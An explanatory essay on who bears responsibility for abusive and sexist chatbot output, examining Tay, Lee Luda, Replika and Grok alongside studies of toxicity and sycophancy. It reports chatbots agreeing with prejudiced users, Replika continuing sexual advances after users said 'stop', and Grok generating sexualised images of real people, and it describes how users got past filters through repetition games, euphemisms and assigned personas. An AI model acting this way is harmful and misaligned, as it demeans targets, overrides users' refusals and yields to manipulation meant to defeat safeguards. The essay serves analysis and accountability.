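# Abusive and sexist chatbot output: how responsibility divides between users and developers

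## Chatbots, abusive output and the people involved

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Since 2016, several public chatbots have produced racist, sexist or sexually abusive material, and each episode has started an argument about who was to blame. In January 2021, South Koreans argued over Lee Luda, a chatbot that the startup Scatter Lab presented as a 20-year-old student and that made hostile remarks about sexual minorities and disabled people. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reported that some people held the company responsible for failing to filter the remarks in advance, while others blamed the people who had misused the chatbot.

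Lee Jae-woong, the former head of the ride-sharing company Socar, took the first view, writing on Facebook that Scatter Lab should have acted against hate speech before it launched the service. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* said that users had "hijacked" the chatbot, which comes close to treating the company as a victim. Press coverage of Microsoft's chatbot Tay had leaned the same way five years earlier. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, noticed that journalists wrote mostly about the people who had goaded Tay and much less about its designers. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (2025) adds a third candidate for responsibility, the online environment in which users swap abusive material and encourage one another.

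Nobody can weigh these answers without knowing who is able to change what a chatbot produces, and at what point.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A modern chatbot is built around a model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns one piece of text into another. The developer sets the weights through training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how the developer first collects text and other material from across the internet and cleans it, which can include filtering out some of the harmful content. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training software adjusts the weights wherever the model makes mistakes. A model that has processed enough romantic English poetry from the 19th century can produce new poems in that style. Similarly, a model can produce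 new contemptuous forum posts if the developer leaves enough of them in the training data.

Pre-training teaches the model to use language, but not how to behave towards users. It learns this in post-training, when the developer trains it further on chosen examples and rewards or penalises its outputs according to human raters' judgements. The model also learns to decline some requests at this stage, a behaviour called refusal.

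The developer or another company then builds the model into a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, and ChatGPT is the product that adds a chat window, web access and other components. One component may be a content filter, a separate program that checks requests or replies and blocks those it classes as harmful. Scatter Lab gave its chatbot Luda a simple filter, a list of keywords and expressions that Luda would not accept. The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, conceded that no keyword filter could prevent every inappropriate conversation, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021).

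When someone uses the finished product, the model receives their message and the earlier conversation, usually preceded by a system prompt. The system prompt contains standing instructions that may set the chatbot's name, tone and limits. The model uses all of this text to generate a reply in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. Instructions from different people can conflict, so developers train their models to rank them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rule book for its models, puts its own fixed rules first, then further instructions from OpenAI, then those of the business that runs the application, then those of the user.

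The user controls only one of several inputs to a chatbot's reply, and normally sees only that input and the reply. OpenAI notes that users may not know that standing instructions, set in the system prompt, exist. A developer's written rules also do not guarantee that a given reply will follow them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully match its rules and that no training can cover every situation. An abusive reply may therefore result from a user's pressure, a gap in training, the system prompt, or some mixture of these, and its wording alone seldom shows which.

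### The four parties

The user is the person who types the request or otherwise steers the chatbot. The developer is the company that builds the chatbot and decides how to train and safeguard it. A safeguard is any measure that makes abusive output less likely, from the choice of training data to the suspension of accounts. The operator offers the chatbot to the public. The developer is often also the operator, as Microsoft was with Tay and Scatter Lab was with Luda. But a shop that runs its customer service on another company's model is only an operator, because it writes a system prompt and chooses where the chatbot appears but did not train the model.

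The target is the person or group that the output insults, sexualises or demeans. Targets often take no part in the conversation and may learn of it late or never. Anthropic allows for such people in its published guidance on how its Claude models should behave. It distinguishes operators and users, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties, whose interests count although they give no instructions.

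Companies use these words differently, which can mislead readers who consult their rules to see who is responsible. OpenAI calls its business customers "developers", which makes them operators in the sense above. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* uses "users" for everyone who submits input to its services, including businesses that build products on them. Any duty that the policy places on "users" therefore applies to those businesses as well as to individuals.

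The division of control has stayed fairly stable while the rules have changed. OpenAI published *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, reorganising its guidance around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still writes the rules, sets the boundaries and trains the models to stay within them. Its business customers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within what remains. This is OpenAI's account of its own arrangements, and it describes who may decide what, which is a separate question from who should answer for the result.

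### What counts as abusive output

Abusive output is text, images or other material from a chatbot that insults, threatens, sexualises or demeans a person or group. It is discriminatory when it does so because of a characteristic such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, and sexist when the characteristic is sex or gender. Sexist and sexual abuse overlap, but a joke that women are stupid is sexist even if it isn't sexual, and a degrading sexual image of a man is abusive whether or not it is also sexist.

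OpenAI has separated general abuse from discriminatory abuse in its rules. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which concerns an older version of the spec, lists one rule against hateful content directed at protected groups and another against engaging in abuse. Separating them makes practical sense because an insult to one person has a single target, who may have invited it, while a slur against a group also insults people who took no part in the conversation and cannot have agreed to it.

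Users ask to be insulted often enough that OpenAI has provided for it. If a user asks for a "roast", a series of comic insults aimed at the user, the chatbot should generally comply, because OpenAI ranks the request above its default rule against abuse. The roast still fits the definition of abusive output because it insults a person, but it is hard to name anyone it wrongs. Calling output "abusive" in this sense therefore does not imply that anyone did wrong by asking for it or supplying it.

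The definition does not depend on what the chatbot meant either. Oh cites the philosophical objection that Tay meant nothing by its posts because it could not think. That may well be right, but it is little comfort to someone described as subhuman in such a post.

Some related cases do not count as abusive output. A chatbot that translates a hateful leaflet for a researcher reproduces abuse without directing it at anyone, and OpenAI's list of rules has a separate entry for transforming sensitive material that a user supplies. Biased decisions are also excluded. Amazon gave up an AI recruitment tool in 2018 after finding that its recommendations disadvantaged women, as The Korea Herald recalled in its report on Luda. The tool discriminated, possibly with worse effects than an insult, but it did not abuse anyone in words or pictures.

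### Three situations that people run together

Reports of a chatbot scandal tend to use "abuse" for at least three different events.

A user might abuse a chatbot by, for example, spending an evening sending sexual insults to one that plays a young woman and gives meek, flirtatious answers. If the program has no experiences, nobody in that conversation is harmed. Such conversations might still cause harm elsewhere, for example by making men more willing to treat women the same way, but that is a claim about human behaviour and needs its own evidence.

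In the second case, the chatbot abuses its user or a group. For example, a student asks for help with an essay and receives a reply that mocks her religion. The reply harms her and, in a weaker sense, everyone who shares her faith. She did nothing to provoke the insult. "Abuses" is shorthand, since the program has no grudge against her.

User reviews of Replika, a companion chatbot, show that customers can be the target of abuse. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) examined these reviews and found that 177 reviewers, 22.1% of the sample, complained of persistent and inappropriate sexual behaviour. Some said the advances continued after they had written "no" or "stop", and one had told the chatbot about an existing relationship. People who write reviews are not a representative sample of users, so the percentage is not a rate for Replika users as a whole.

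In the third situation, a user abuses another person with the chatbot's help. For example, an office worker asks for a degrading poem about a named colleague and posts it in the firm's group chat. This harms the colleague, who neither used the chatbot nor agreed to its terms. The user chose the victim and spread the poem, and the developer's product generated it.

The Luda affair involved at least two of these at once, which is partly why people talked past each other. According to Oh, the first complaints were about users who traded instructions for drawing the chatbot into sexual talk, and people discovered its hostile remarks about minorities only afterwards. Blaming users is a natural response to the first complaint, but it applies to the second only if users also caused the remarks. Lee Jae-woong, who spoke of hateful and discriminatory messages, was plainly addressing the second.

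### Offensive or unlawful, public or private

Much abusive output is offensive but lawful. In many countries, this includes crude generalisations about women. Output is unlawful when it amounts to a crime or gives somebody grounds to sue, as sexual images of children and some false accusations against real people do. Courts can rule on unlawful output, while offensive but lawful output is left to companies' own rules, customers and public criticism.

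Companies' rules restrict some output that is legal. Anthropic's guidance lists highly discriminatory jokes, many of which are legal, alongside defamatory claims about real people as things a thoughtful employee would not want Claude to write. Anthropic says such jokes could be hurtful and could embarrass the company.

In 2016, Scherer thought the legal question hardly mattered for chatbots and doubted that the public figures Tay had insulted would sue for defamation. That was a sensible guess about insulting posts, but it has not held for images. Around the turn of 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (renamed SpaceXAI and then SpaceX Super Intelligence during 2026), produced sexualised pictures of real people, including children, without their consent. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reported that by July the company was being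 sued over child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from Grok and was itself suing a user.

Who made the output public is a separate question from whether it was legal. Tay posted on Twitter, nearly 100,000 times in less than a day by Scherer's count, so Microsoft's own account published each insult. Luda talked to one person at a time on Facebook Messenger, and its remarks became public because users shared screenshots. Whoever makes a private chatbot's remarks public could always have chosen not to share them.

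How much it matters whether the output is shared depends on the situation. The office worker's poem does its main damage when it reaches the group chat. If it had stayed on the worker's screen, the colleague might never have known about it. The student whose religion the chatbot mocked has already read the reply, so keeping it private does not protect her. In many countries, it is a crime to make or keep sexual images of children even if nobody else sees them.

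Private output is also harder to investigate. Anyone can read a public exchange from the beginning, but a user's screenshot of a private one may omit the messages that led up to the reply. Outsiders who want to know whether the user provoked the abuse depend on the user's honesty or the operator's records.

### The main cases

- March 2016: Microsoft withdraws Tay within a day of its launch, after racist and sexist posts on Twitter.
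- January 2021: Scatter Lab suspends Lee Luda on the 11th, less than three weeks after its launch.
- April 2025: *AI-induced sexual harassment* documents Replika users' complaints of unwanted sexual advances.
- 2025: Grok calls itself a mechanised Adolf Hitler, an episode that InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска* (2026) later recalled.
- December 2025 to January 2026: Grok produces sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request.
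- July 2026: xAI, already a defendant over such images, sues one of its users over them.
- August 2026: users exploit a flaw to make Grok post offensive messages about Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026).
- November 2026: two state attorneys general sue several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, as reported in Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

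## How users bring a chatbot to produce abuse

The users who made Grok post insults about Musk in August 2026 had to find a flaw and exploit it to trick the chatbot. Many of those who obtained sexualised pictures from Grok the previous winter had simply asked for them.

### Manipulation, requests and accidents

Manipulation means getting output that the developer tried to prevent, by disguise, persistence or use of a flaw. A user disguises a request by making it look harmless, so that the content filter passes it or the model does not refuse. Persistence can work because models generate their replies partly by chance. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes answered a request it had refused earlier, so a user could succeed just by asking again. A flaw is a feature that lets users do something its designers did not intend.

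Some users openly ask for abuse, such as a joke that demeans women, and the chatbot writes it. These users want abuse as much as those who manipulate the chatbot, and may do as much harm with it, but they have no obstacle to get around.

People can also set off abuse by accident. In August 2026, *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups* (Tangermann and Christian, 2026) reported openly racist answers from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. A few days later, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout also noticed racist bias in Google's summaries. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) repeated and extended the comedian's test and found racist bias in Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude's answers about Algerians and Roma. These testers were looking for bias, and asking about being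 alone with a particular group may itself reflect prejudice. But it is not a request for an insult, and a nervous person could type the question without wanting one.

Finally, the developer can introduce a fault that makes abuse more likely in every conversation, whatever users type, as xAI did when it changed Grok's instructions in 2025.

Sorting a case into one of these groups requires knowing what the user wanted and what the developer had tried to prevent. If a developer builds no safeguards, nobody can manipulate its chatbot under this definition, because there is nothing to defeat. The same message can therefore be manipulation on one company's chatbot and a plain request on another's. This seems right, because the term describes what the user had to overcome rather than how nasty the request was. A ban on abuse in the terms of use hardly counts as an attempt to prevent it if the company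 does nothing to enforce the ban.

Some ways of getting a chatbot to produce abuse require the user to supply more of it than others. At one extreme, the user dictates every word, and much of the trouble with Tay began that way.

### Tay and the repetition of users' words

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as an experiment in "conversational understanding". Tay imitated a 19-year-old American woman, replied to other accounts and captioned photos people sent it. Microsoft had built it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. The company had some reason for confidence, because it had released similar chatbots in China and Japan without seeing anything like what followed, as BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* noted.

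Tay gained more than 50,000 followers and posted more than 96,000 times, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). It was online for about 16 hours, so it posted roughly 100 times a minute, too fast for staff to read each post before it went out.

According to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a few hours after Tay's launch someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to its account and urged readers to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. BuzzFeed News found that users of another board, 8chan, had joined in.

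Users made Microsoft's chatbot Tay post abuse mainly through a "repeat after me" game, in which it posted whatever they said next. The users wrote every word, but Microsoft provided the function that copied their words without adequate checks and the account that published them under Tay's name. The function had an innocent purpose. Fortune (2016) pointed out that older chatbots, including SmarterChild in the late 1990s, had also repeated people's statements to keep them talking.

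Microsoft employees told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity, and the chatbot gave bland stock answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. But Fortune reported that Microsoft had apparently not set up automated filters for specific terms. The safeguards gave little protection. In one exchange reproduced by BuzzFeed News, Tay declined to comment when a user tried to draw it into an antisemitic remark, but made the remark once the user started the repeating game. Other users took the caption feature, which circled a face in a photo and added a message, and used it on pictures of Hitler.

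A report by The Verge, reprinted in full by Zeus News (2016), traced many of Tay's nastiest posts to users who had dictated them, but also found some that nobody had dictated. When a user asked during an unremarkable conversation whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Hitler had invented atheism. Asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied, "It was made up". Within 15 hours Tay called feminism a cancer and also posted that it loved feminism, which supports The Verge's conclusion that it had no coherent ideology.

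The source of this material is less clear. Before the launch, the Microsoft researcher Kati London told BuzzFeed News that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and the outlet concluded that users had taught it hatred. TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline* described Tay as building other users' statements into its replies. If so, the person who asked about Gervais may have received a reply that included something another user had typed earlier.

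The security blog flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that the repeating game was a scripted rule left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot program. It blames poor quality control at Microsoft rather than a machine that learned to hate. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student at George Mason University, came to the same view after examining Tay's behaviour from outside. Microsoft has never said publicly whether the game was built in or learned. If the blog is right, the people who played the game were using a function that Microsoft had left switched on, and they taught Tay nothing by playing. That would explain the dictated posts but not the answer about Gervais.

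Microsoft began deleting the worst posts and took Tay offline in the early hours of 24 March. Its explanations changed over the next two days. The company first said that Tay was still learning and that some of its replies were "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". It then spoke of a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills. On 25 March Peter Lee, a senior research executive at Microsoft, published a longer statement on the company's blog. He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. In the same statement he said that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" for the posts and took full responsibility for not having seen the possibility in advance. People who cite the statement for the attack alone leave out half of it. (Whether Microsoft should have foreseen the attack depends on arguments about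 foreseeable misuse, which need separate treatment.)

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent, but Tay came back five days later, on 30 March. It posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" to itself and other accounts several times a second. Fortune (2016) reported that the posts filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft made the profile private. Microsoft said it had put Tay online by mistake during testing.

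Some of these users fit the definition of manipulation much better than others. The user who turned to the repeating game after a refusal was plainly manipulating Tay, because he used a flaw to get a remark it had just refused to make. Someone who used the game from the start to dictate an insult is harder to classify. If Microsoft's filters should have caught the insult, this was manipulation too. If Microsoft had done nothing to stop such insults, the user made something closer to a plain request. Coordinating with other users does not turn such a request into manipulation.

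The question about Gervais was an accidental trigger. The person who asked about the Holocaust may have been baiting Tay, but asking an open question is not manipulation, whatever the motive. Tay's return on 30 March was Microsoft's own mistake, although its posts that day were more of a nuisance than abuse. "Coordinated attack" is a fair description of much of what happened to Tay, but not of the replies that nobody had sought. The reports do not count the posts of each kind, so the proportions are unknown.

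### Learning from users after release

When a user dictates an insult to a chatbot, the chatbot repeats it to that user. If the chatbot also learns from its conversations, it may repeat the insult to someone else days later, in different words. In that case, the user contributes examples or ratings, and the developer allows them to affect other users by training on them without enough checking.

Most current chatbots are less open to corruption by users than Tay was thought to be. Their weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, so a user's messages influence that conversation but do not retrain the model for everyone. Developers can still collect conversations and ratings for later training, but the delay gives them time to remove bad material if they can recognise it.

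*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju et al., 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark in which a classifier learns to tell safe from toxic language using data from two kinds of people. "Helpers" engage in good faith, while "trolls" supply bad data, some of it deliberately. A developer can use the classifier to decide which replies a chatbot may give, but if it has learned from trolls, it will let abuse through.

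The researchers found that judging users by everything they had contributed generally detected trolls better than judging each example by itself, because a troll tends to misbehave repeatedly. Results were similar on real conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had released to the public. Any method that relies on a user's record is still likely to struggle with people who deliberately build up a good one.

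### Agreeing with a hostile speaker

A user can also get abuse from a chatbot by expressing a prejudice that the chatbot then agrees with. A reply such as "I agree with you" is harmless on its own and becomes abusive only when it answers a prejudiced statement, so a check that examines only the reply will miss it.

*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways in which a chatbot can do harm. ("E2E", or end-to-end, means that the system learns to reply directly from examples of conversation.) In the instigator effect, also named after Tay, the chatbot generates harmful content itself. In the yea-sayer effect, it agrees with a harmful statement or responds to it inadequately. This is also called the ELIZA effect, after Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which turned users' own sentences back on them. In the impostor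 effect, it gives unsafe advice, for instance on drinking alcohol while taking strong painkillers. Such advice can kill, but it falls outside abusive output because it does not demean anyone.

One cited example of a yea-sayer is Zo, Microsoft's replacement for Tay. When researchers told Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, it replied with a disparaging remark about women, without being asked to repeat anything.

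To test for instigation, Dinan and colleagues gave five systems 180 inputs in each of four settings: friendly chat, ordinary tweets, hostile messages, and conversations in which people had tried to goad a chatbot. Three automatic tools then checked the replies. The table gives the share of replies that at least one tool marked as unsafe.

| System | Friendly chat | Ordinary tweets | Hostile messages | Deliberate goading |
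|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (small) | 1.1% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 19.4% |
| BlenderBot (large) | 2.8% | 15.0% | 28.3% | 23.3% |
| DialoGPT | 8.9% | 13.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.8% | 11.1% | 40.6% | 36.1% |
| Kuki | 6.1% | 9.4% | 26.7% | 9.4% |

All five systems gave far more unsafe replies to hostile messages than to friendly ones. In four of the five, deliberate goading produced fewer unsafe replies than plain hostility did. The researchers suggest that the goading was subtler, so either the chatbots did not detect it or the detection tools missed the offensive replies. One tool wrongly flagged a remark about preferring whiskey to wine, and their results seldom matched. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the gap between replies to friendly and hostile messages is too wide to dismiss.

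In a second test, the researchers checked whether the chatbots would agree with prejudiced statements. They put together 170 insulting generalisations, each pairing a social group with a negative adjective. A classifier that took the context into account marked 22% of the small BlenderBot's replies as offensive and 89% of GPT-2's. The researchers also phrased each generalisation in three ways, for example with and without "I think". A program that rated whether the replies' tone was positive gave all three of the small BlenderBot's replies the same rating in only 29% of cases, so someone who voiced a prejudice might get agreement or mild dissent depending on trivial changes in wording.

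These are old systems, and developers have since added much more post-training. But post-training can itself encourage models to agree with users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy, because developers reward replies that human raters like, and people tend to like being agreed with. In a review of the evidence, *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) reports that models trained for user satisfaction often endorse false or harmful beliefs, and that researchers at Anthropic found larger models can be more prone to sycophancy than smaller ones.

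Recent measurements suggest that outright agreement has become less of a problem than a failure to object. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares a model's independent assessment of an opinion with its reply to a user who holds it. Full agreement was the least common response. But Meta's Llama partly agreed with the user in 46.8% of the cases where it had independently disagreed. GPT-5 more often avoided the issue, taking no position in 17.6% of the cases where it had disagreed. The study covered many kinds of opinion, perhaps few of them hateful. Its figures show that models generally soften their disagreement, which might benefit a bigot, but they do not measure how often models approve of bigotry.

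The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, put six models through more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025 to test whether they could detect and counter antisemitic and extremist material (ADL, 2026). Overall scores ranged from 80 for Claude to 21 for Grok, with ChatGPT at 57 and Gemini at 49, according to Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism*, and every model had gaps. The results describe the models of that time. The tests also covered statements against Zionism, and people disagree about which of those are hateful. Even so, the users' side was the same for every model, so differences this large must come mostly from what the developers did.

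Hostile input still affects models with little safety training. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), more toxic inputs led to more toxic outputs, while harmless inputs generally led to harmless ones. Models that developers had fine-tuned to avoid toxicity produced less of it.

Hostile users are common. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5% and 30% of what users say to chatbots is abusive. According to a survey covered in Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026), a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. Most of them were presumably annoyed with the software and did not want it to insult anybody else. So a developer must expect its chatbot to receive a lot of hostile language from people who are not trying to manipulate it.

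### Reusing what other people wrote

Some chatbots select their replies from a store of sentences written by people instead of composing them, as Lee Luda did with messages from private conversations. A user who only raises a subject may get a contemptuous reply if the store contains one about it. The developer makes this possible by choosing whose messages to store and how carefully to screen them. The result is closer to an accident than to manipulation, unless the user knows what is in the store and tries to elicit it.

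Systems that compose their own replies can come close to the same thing. Dinan and colleagues tested DialoGPT, a Microsoft system trained on conversations from the discussion site Reddit. More than half of its replies to the insulting generalisations first expressed puzzlement that the speaker was "being downvoted" (marked down by other Reddit users), then agreed, although nobody in the test had voted on anything. Reddit users write this way to sympathise with an unpopular comment, and DialoGPT reproduced the pattern in response to bigotry.

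Cleaning the training data helps, but it does not entirely prevent users from drawing abusive replies from a chatbot. Dinan and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which chatbots trained on clean data still gave replies that readers could take as flirtatious, or answered abuse with aggression. A remark that was innocent in its original conversation can be offensive as a reply to something else.

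### Playing an assigned character

Users can get abusive replies while writing little abuse themselves by asking a chatbot to play a character. Given a name or short description, the model generates what such a person might say. If its training data associates the character with cruelty, cruel replies fit the instructions. The developer makes this possible by building a model that imitates people on request and by letting the character override the model's usual restraint.

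Deshpande and colleagues tested this in March 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They assigned it 90 characters, including politicians, dictators, journalists, athletes, ordinary names from six countries and bare descriptions such as "a good person" or "a bad person". For each character, they collected remarks about countries, religions, professions, sexual orientations and other subjects, and had the model complete 2,000 unfinished phrases, which produced more than half a million outputs in total. Perspective, an automatic tool, scored each output from 0 to 1 for toxicity. The prompts in the main comparisons asked for something negative about the subject, so they combined a direct request with an assigned character.

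With no character to play, the model answered only 13% of requests meant to draw out toxic replies, and its toxicity score averaged 0.11. When it played "a bad person", it answered 96% of them and scored 0.62. As "a good person", it scored 0.06. The requests were the same each time, so playing "a bad person" made the model both far less likely to refuse and more toxic when it answered. The researchers used the highest score from five replies each time, which overstates how toxic a typical reply was, but they did this for every character.

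Even a character who isn't wicked could make the model more abusive. Telling it to play the boxer Muhammad Ali roughly tripled its toxicity compared with the default. Average toxicity scores were 0.40 for dictators, 0.29 for journalists and 0.15 for businesspeople. The researchers also asked an older OpenAI model how likely each character was to be good or bad, and its answers correlated strongly with the toxicity scores (0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match). So when someone assigns a character by name, the model's own associations with that name strongly influence how abusive the replies are.

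Deshpande and colleagues set the characters through the system prompt. A business could give its chatbot a lively personality in the same way, which would put customers who want nothing offensive at risk of abusive replies. Even when the researchers neutrally asked for a remark about a subject, more than 8% of the replies scored above 0.5 for toxicity. In an ordinary chat window, users can also ask for a character in their own messages. Users who do this to get round a refusal are manipulating the chatbot, but an abusive reply is an accident if they only want an entertaining conversation with a historical figure.

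Characters still affect later models. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 answered a standard questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters. Their scores for care and fairness were consistently low, even where their scores for loyalty, authority or purity reached the top of the scale. This shows that the models will adopt a toxic character's values, but the questionnaire doesn't measure how often they would act on those values in conversation.

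Developers can also worsen the problem by making characters more convincing. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes studies from 2025 in which extra role-play training made models better at staying in character but less safe with some characters and in some scenarios. Companies that sell chatbots as companions or fictional characters have a commercial reason to want models that stay in character.

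## Sexist abuse and chatbots presented as women

A developer chooses a chatbot's name, age and sex before anyone uses it. Scatter Lab presented its chatbot Lee Luda as a 20-year-old female student, and within a week of the launch users were swapping advice on how to draw it into sexual talk. Some critics said the choice of character had contributed to this behaviour. Others thought only the users were at fault.

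### Permitting, inviting and causing

A design permits abuse if it leaves people free to commit it, as a shop permits theft by leaving its stock on the pavement overnight. It invites abuse if some feature makes people more likely to choose it, for instance by suggesting that abuse is welcome or by rewarding it with an entertaining reply. A fairground stall where customers throw wet sponges at a man in the stocks invites them to throw. A design causes abuse if the abuse occurs without anyone having chosen it, as a shelf that falls on a customer causes an injury whatever the customer intended.

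Inviting abuse is not always wrong, since a man who volunteers for the stocks has agreed to it. It can also be unintentional. A company may want its chatbot to seem warm and then find that some users take the warmth as permission to say anything.

A fairly simple way to test whether a feature invites abuse is to change only that feature and see whether people behave differently. If a chatbot with a young man's name and picture received as many sexual insults as one with a young woman's, the female character would not have invited the insults, although weak safeguards might still have permitted them.

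### Lee Luda's twenty days

Before Luda, Scatter Lab sold apps that analysed people's private messages. One of them, Science of Love, charged users about $4.50 to submit a conversation from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service. According to Oh, the app then used signs such as reply times and emoticons to estimate whether the other person had romantic feelings for them.

The company trained Luda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users of Science of Love and a second app, Text At, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. It also programmed Luda to choose its replies from a separate database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. In a later account, which Oh translates, the company says that it removed messages that did not suit a female student, such as those about military service or professional work. The company therefore fitted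 what Luda could say, as well as how it looked, to the character.

Luda opened to the public on 23 December 2020 and gained more than 750,000 users in about three weeks. Over 80% of them were teenagers, according to Lee Hyo-jin's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*. On 30 December a post that treated Luda as a sexual object appeared on Arca.live, a forum used mostly by men, and guides to getting sexual replies followed. Scatter Lab had blocked explicit sexual words, so some users turned to euphemisms, as Choi reported in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy* (Iruda is another spelling of the name). This was manipulation, because they knew the company was trying to stop them and deliberately got around the block.

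Kim Jong-yoon, the chief executive, responded on the company's blog on 8 January. He said that, from the company's experience with earlier services, socially unacceptable behaviour towards an AI was "obvious and fully expected". He conceded that keyword filters had limits and said staff were adding banned words as they noticed gaps. He planned to use the hostile messages as training material, with people labelling what was acceptable, and hoped for first results by the end of March. According to The Korea Herald, he also told the public that setting the AI as male or female made no big difference to such harassment.

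The service stayed open, and screenshots began to spread in which Luda replied with disgust to questions about lesbians and the subway seats reserved for pregnant women. It also said that it hated Black people and called the people behind the #MeToo movement "just ignorant", according to South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech*. Luda, which was presented as a young woman, was thus giving some users sexist answers while others sent it sexist messages. Scatter Lab apologised and suspended Luda on 11 January. Four days later it decided to discard Luda's database and conversation model once the official investigations were over, as Koo reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*.

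Kim compared Luda to a young child who had not yet learned which behaviour was disrespectful. But by Kim's own account, Luda did not learn directly from its conversations with the public, so the comparison is misleading if it suggests that users taught it to behave badly. When users asked about lesbians, Luda's replies were already in the database or were ones the software had already learned to prefer.

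Oh finds it hard to blame the developers alone, because nobody outside the company knows what the original messages contained and it seems unlikely that couples' chats were full of hatred of gay people. But with 100 million messages to choose from, the software needed only one contemptuous message that seemed to fit the question. Some of the replies may have been harmless in their original context, such as a complaint about an insect or a horror film. The user could not know any of this, whereas Scatter Lab had chosen the messages and sorted them by subject to suit the character. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* reports that the company said in its apology that hateful expressions about particular groups had come up during beta testing. Contempt is harder to search for than military service, so a careful company might have missed some of it. But the design caused these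 remarks, not the people who harassed Luda.

Responsibility for the sexual conversations is harder to divide. Users started them, sometimes with considerable effort, but Luda drew on messages that young women had sent in romantic relationships, so it was likely to answer an advance as a girlfriend might. Users would have found a chatbot that gave impersonal replies much less fun to harass.

### Was the young woman a foreseeable target?

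Lee Jae-woong, the former head of Socar, criticised the missing safeguards and also questioned why the developers had modelled Luda on a 20-year-old woman, when women that young are easy targets for sexual harassment in South Korea. He wrote that the developers would have chosen a different age and gender if they had considered this.

Scatter Lab gave two explanations for presenting its chatbot as a woman. Kim said that the company was considering both male and female chatbots and that the female one happened to be ready first. Yaeji Choi, the chief product officer, said in a broadcast interview that most of the development team were women, who thought they would be better at creating a female character. She added that the chatbot was mainly intended for teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Oh is unconvinced, pointing out that the chief executive, the co-founders and most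 of the company's engineers were men.

Both explanations may be true, and it is reasonable to offer young women a chatbot that resembles a friend of their own age. But both leave out harassment, which Kim said the company had fully expected. A company that expects sexual abuse and still gives its chatbot a character likely to attract it has knowingly taken a risk. It would be useful to know what the company did about that risk besides compiling a list of words.

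This charge uncomfortably resembles the old excuse that a woman brought harassment on herself by the way she dressed, but the resemblance is only partial. A real 20-year-old woman is entitled to look as she likes, and no one should ask her to change to keep men polite. Luda's age, face and crop top were a company's product decisions. Asking Scatter Lab to reconsider them does not restrict any real woman or excuse the users.

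If every company avoided young female characters because some men harass them, though, those men would in effect decide which characters everyone else could have. The young women Scatter Lab hoped to attract would lose a character they might have liked. This is a good reason to keep such characters, but with stronger safeguards than a weather service has.

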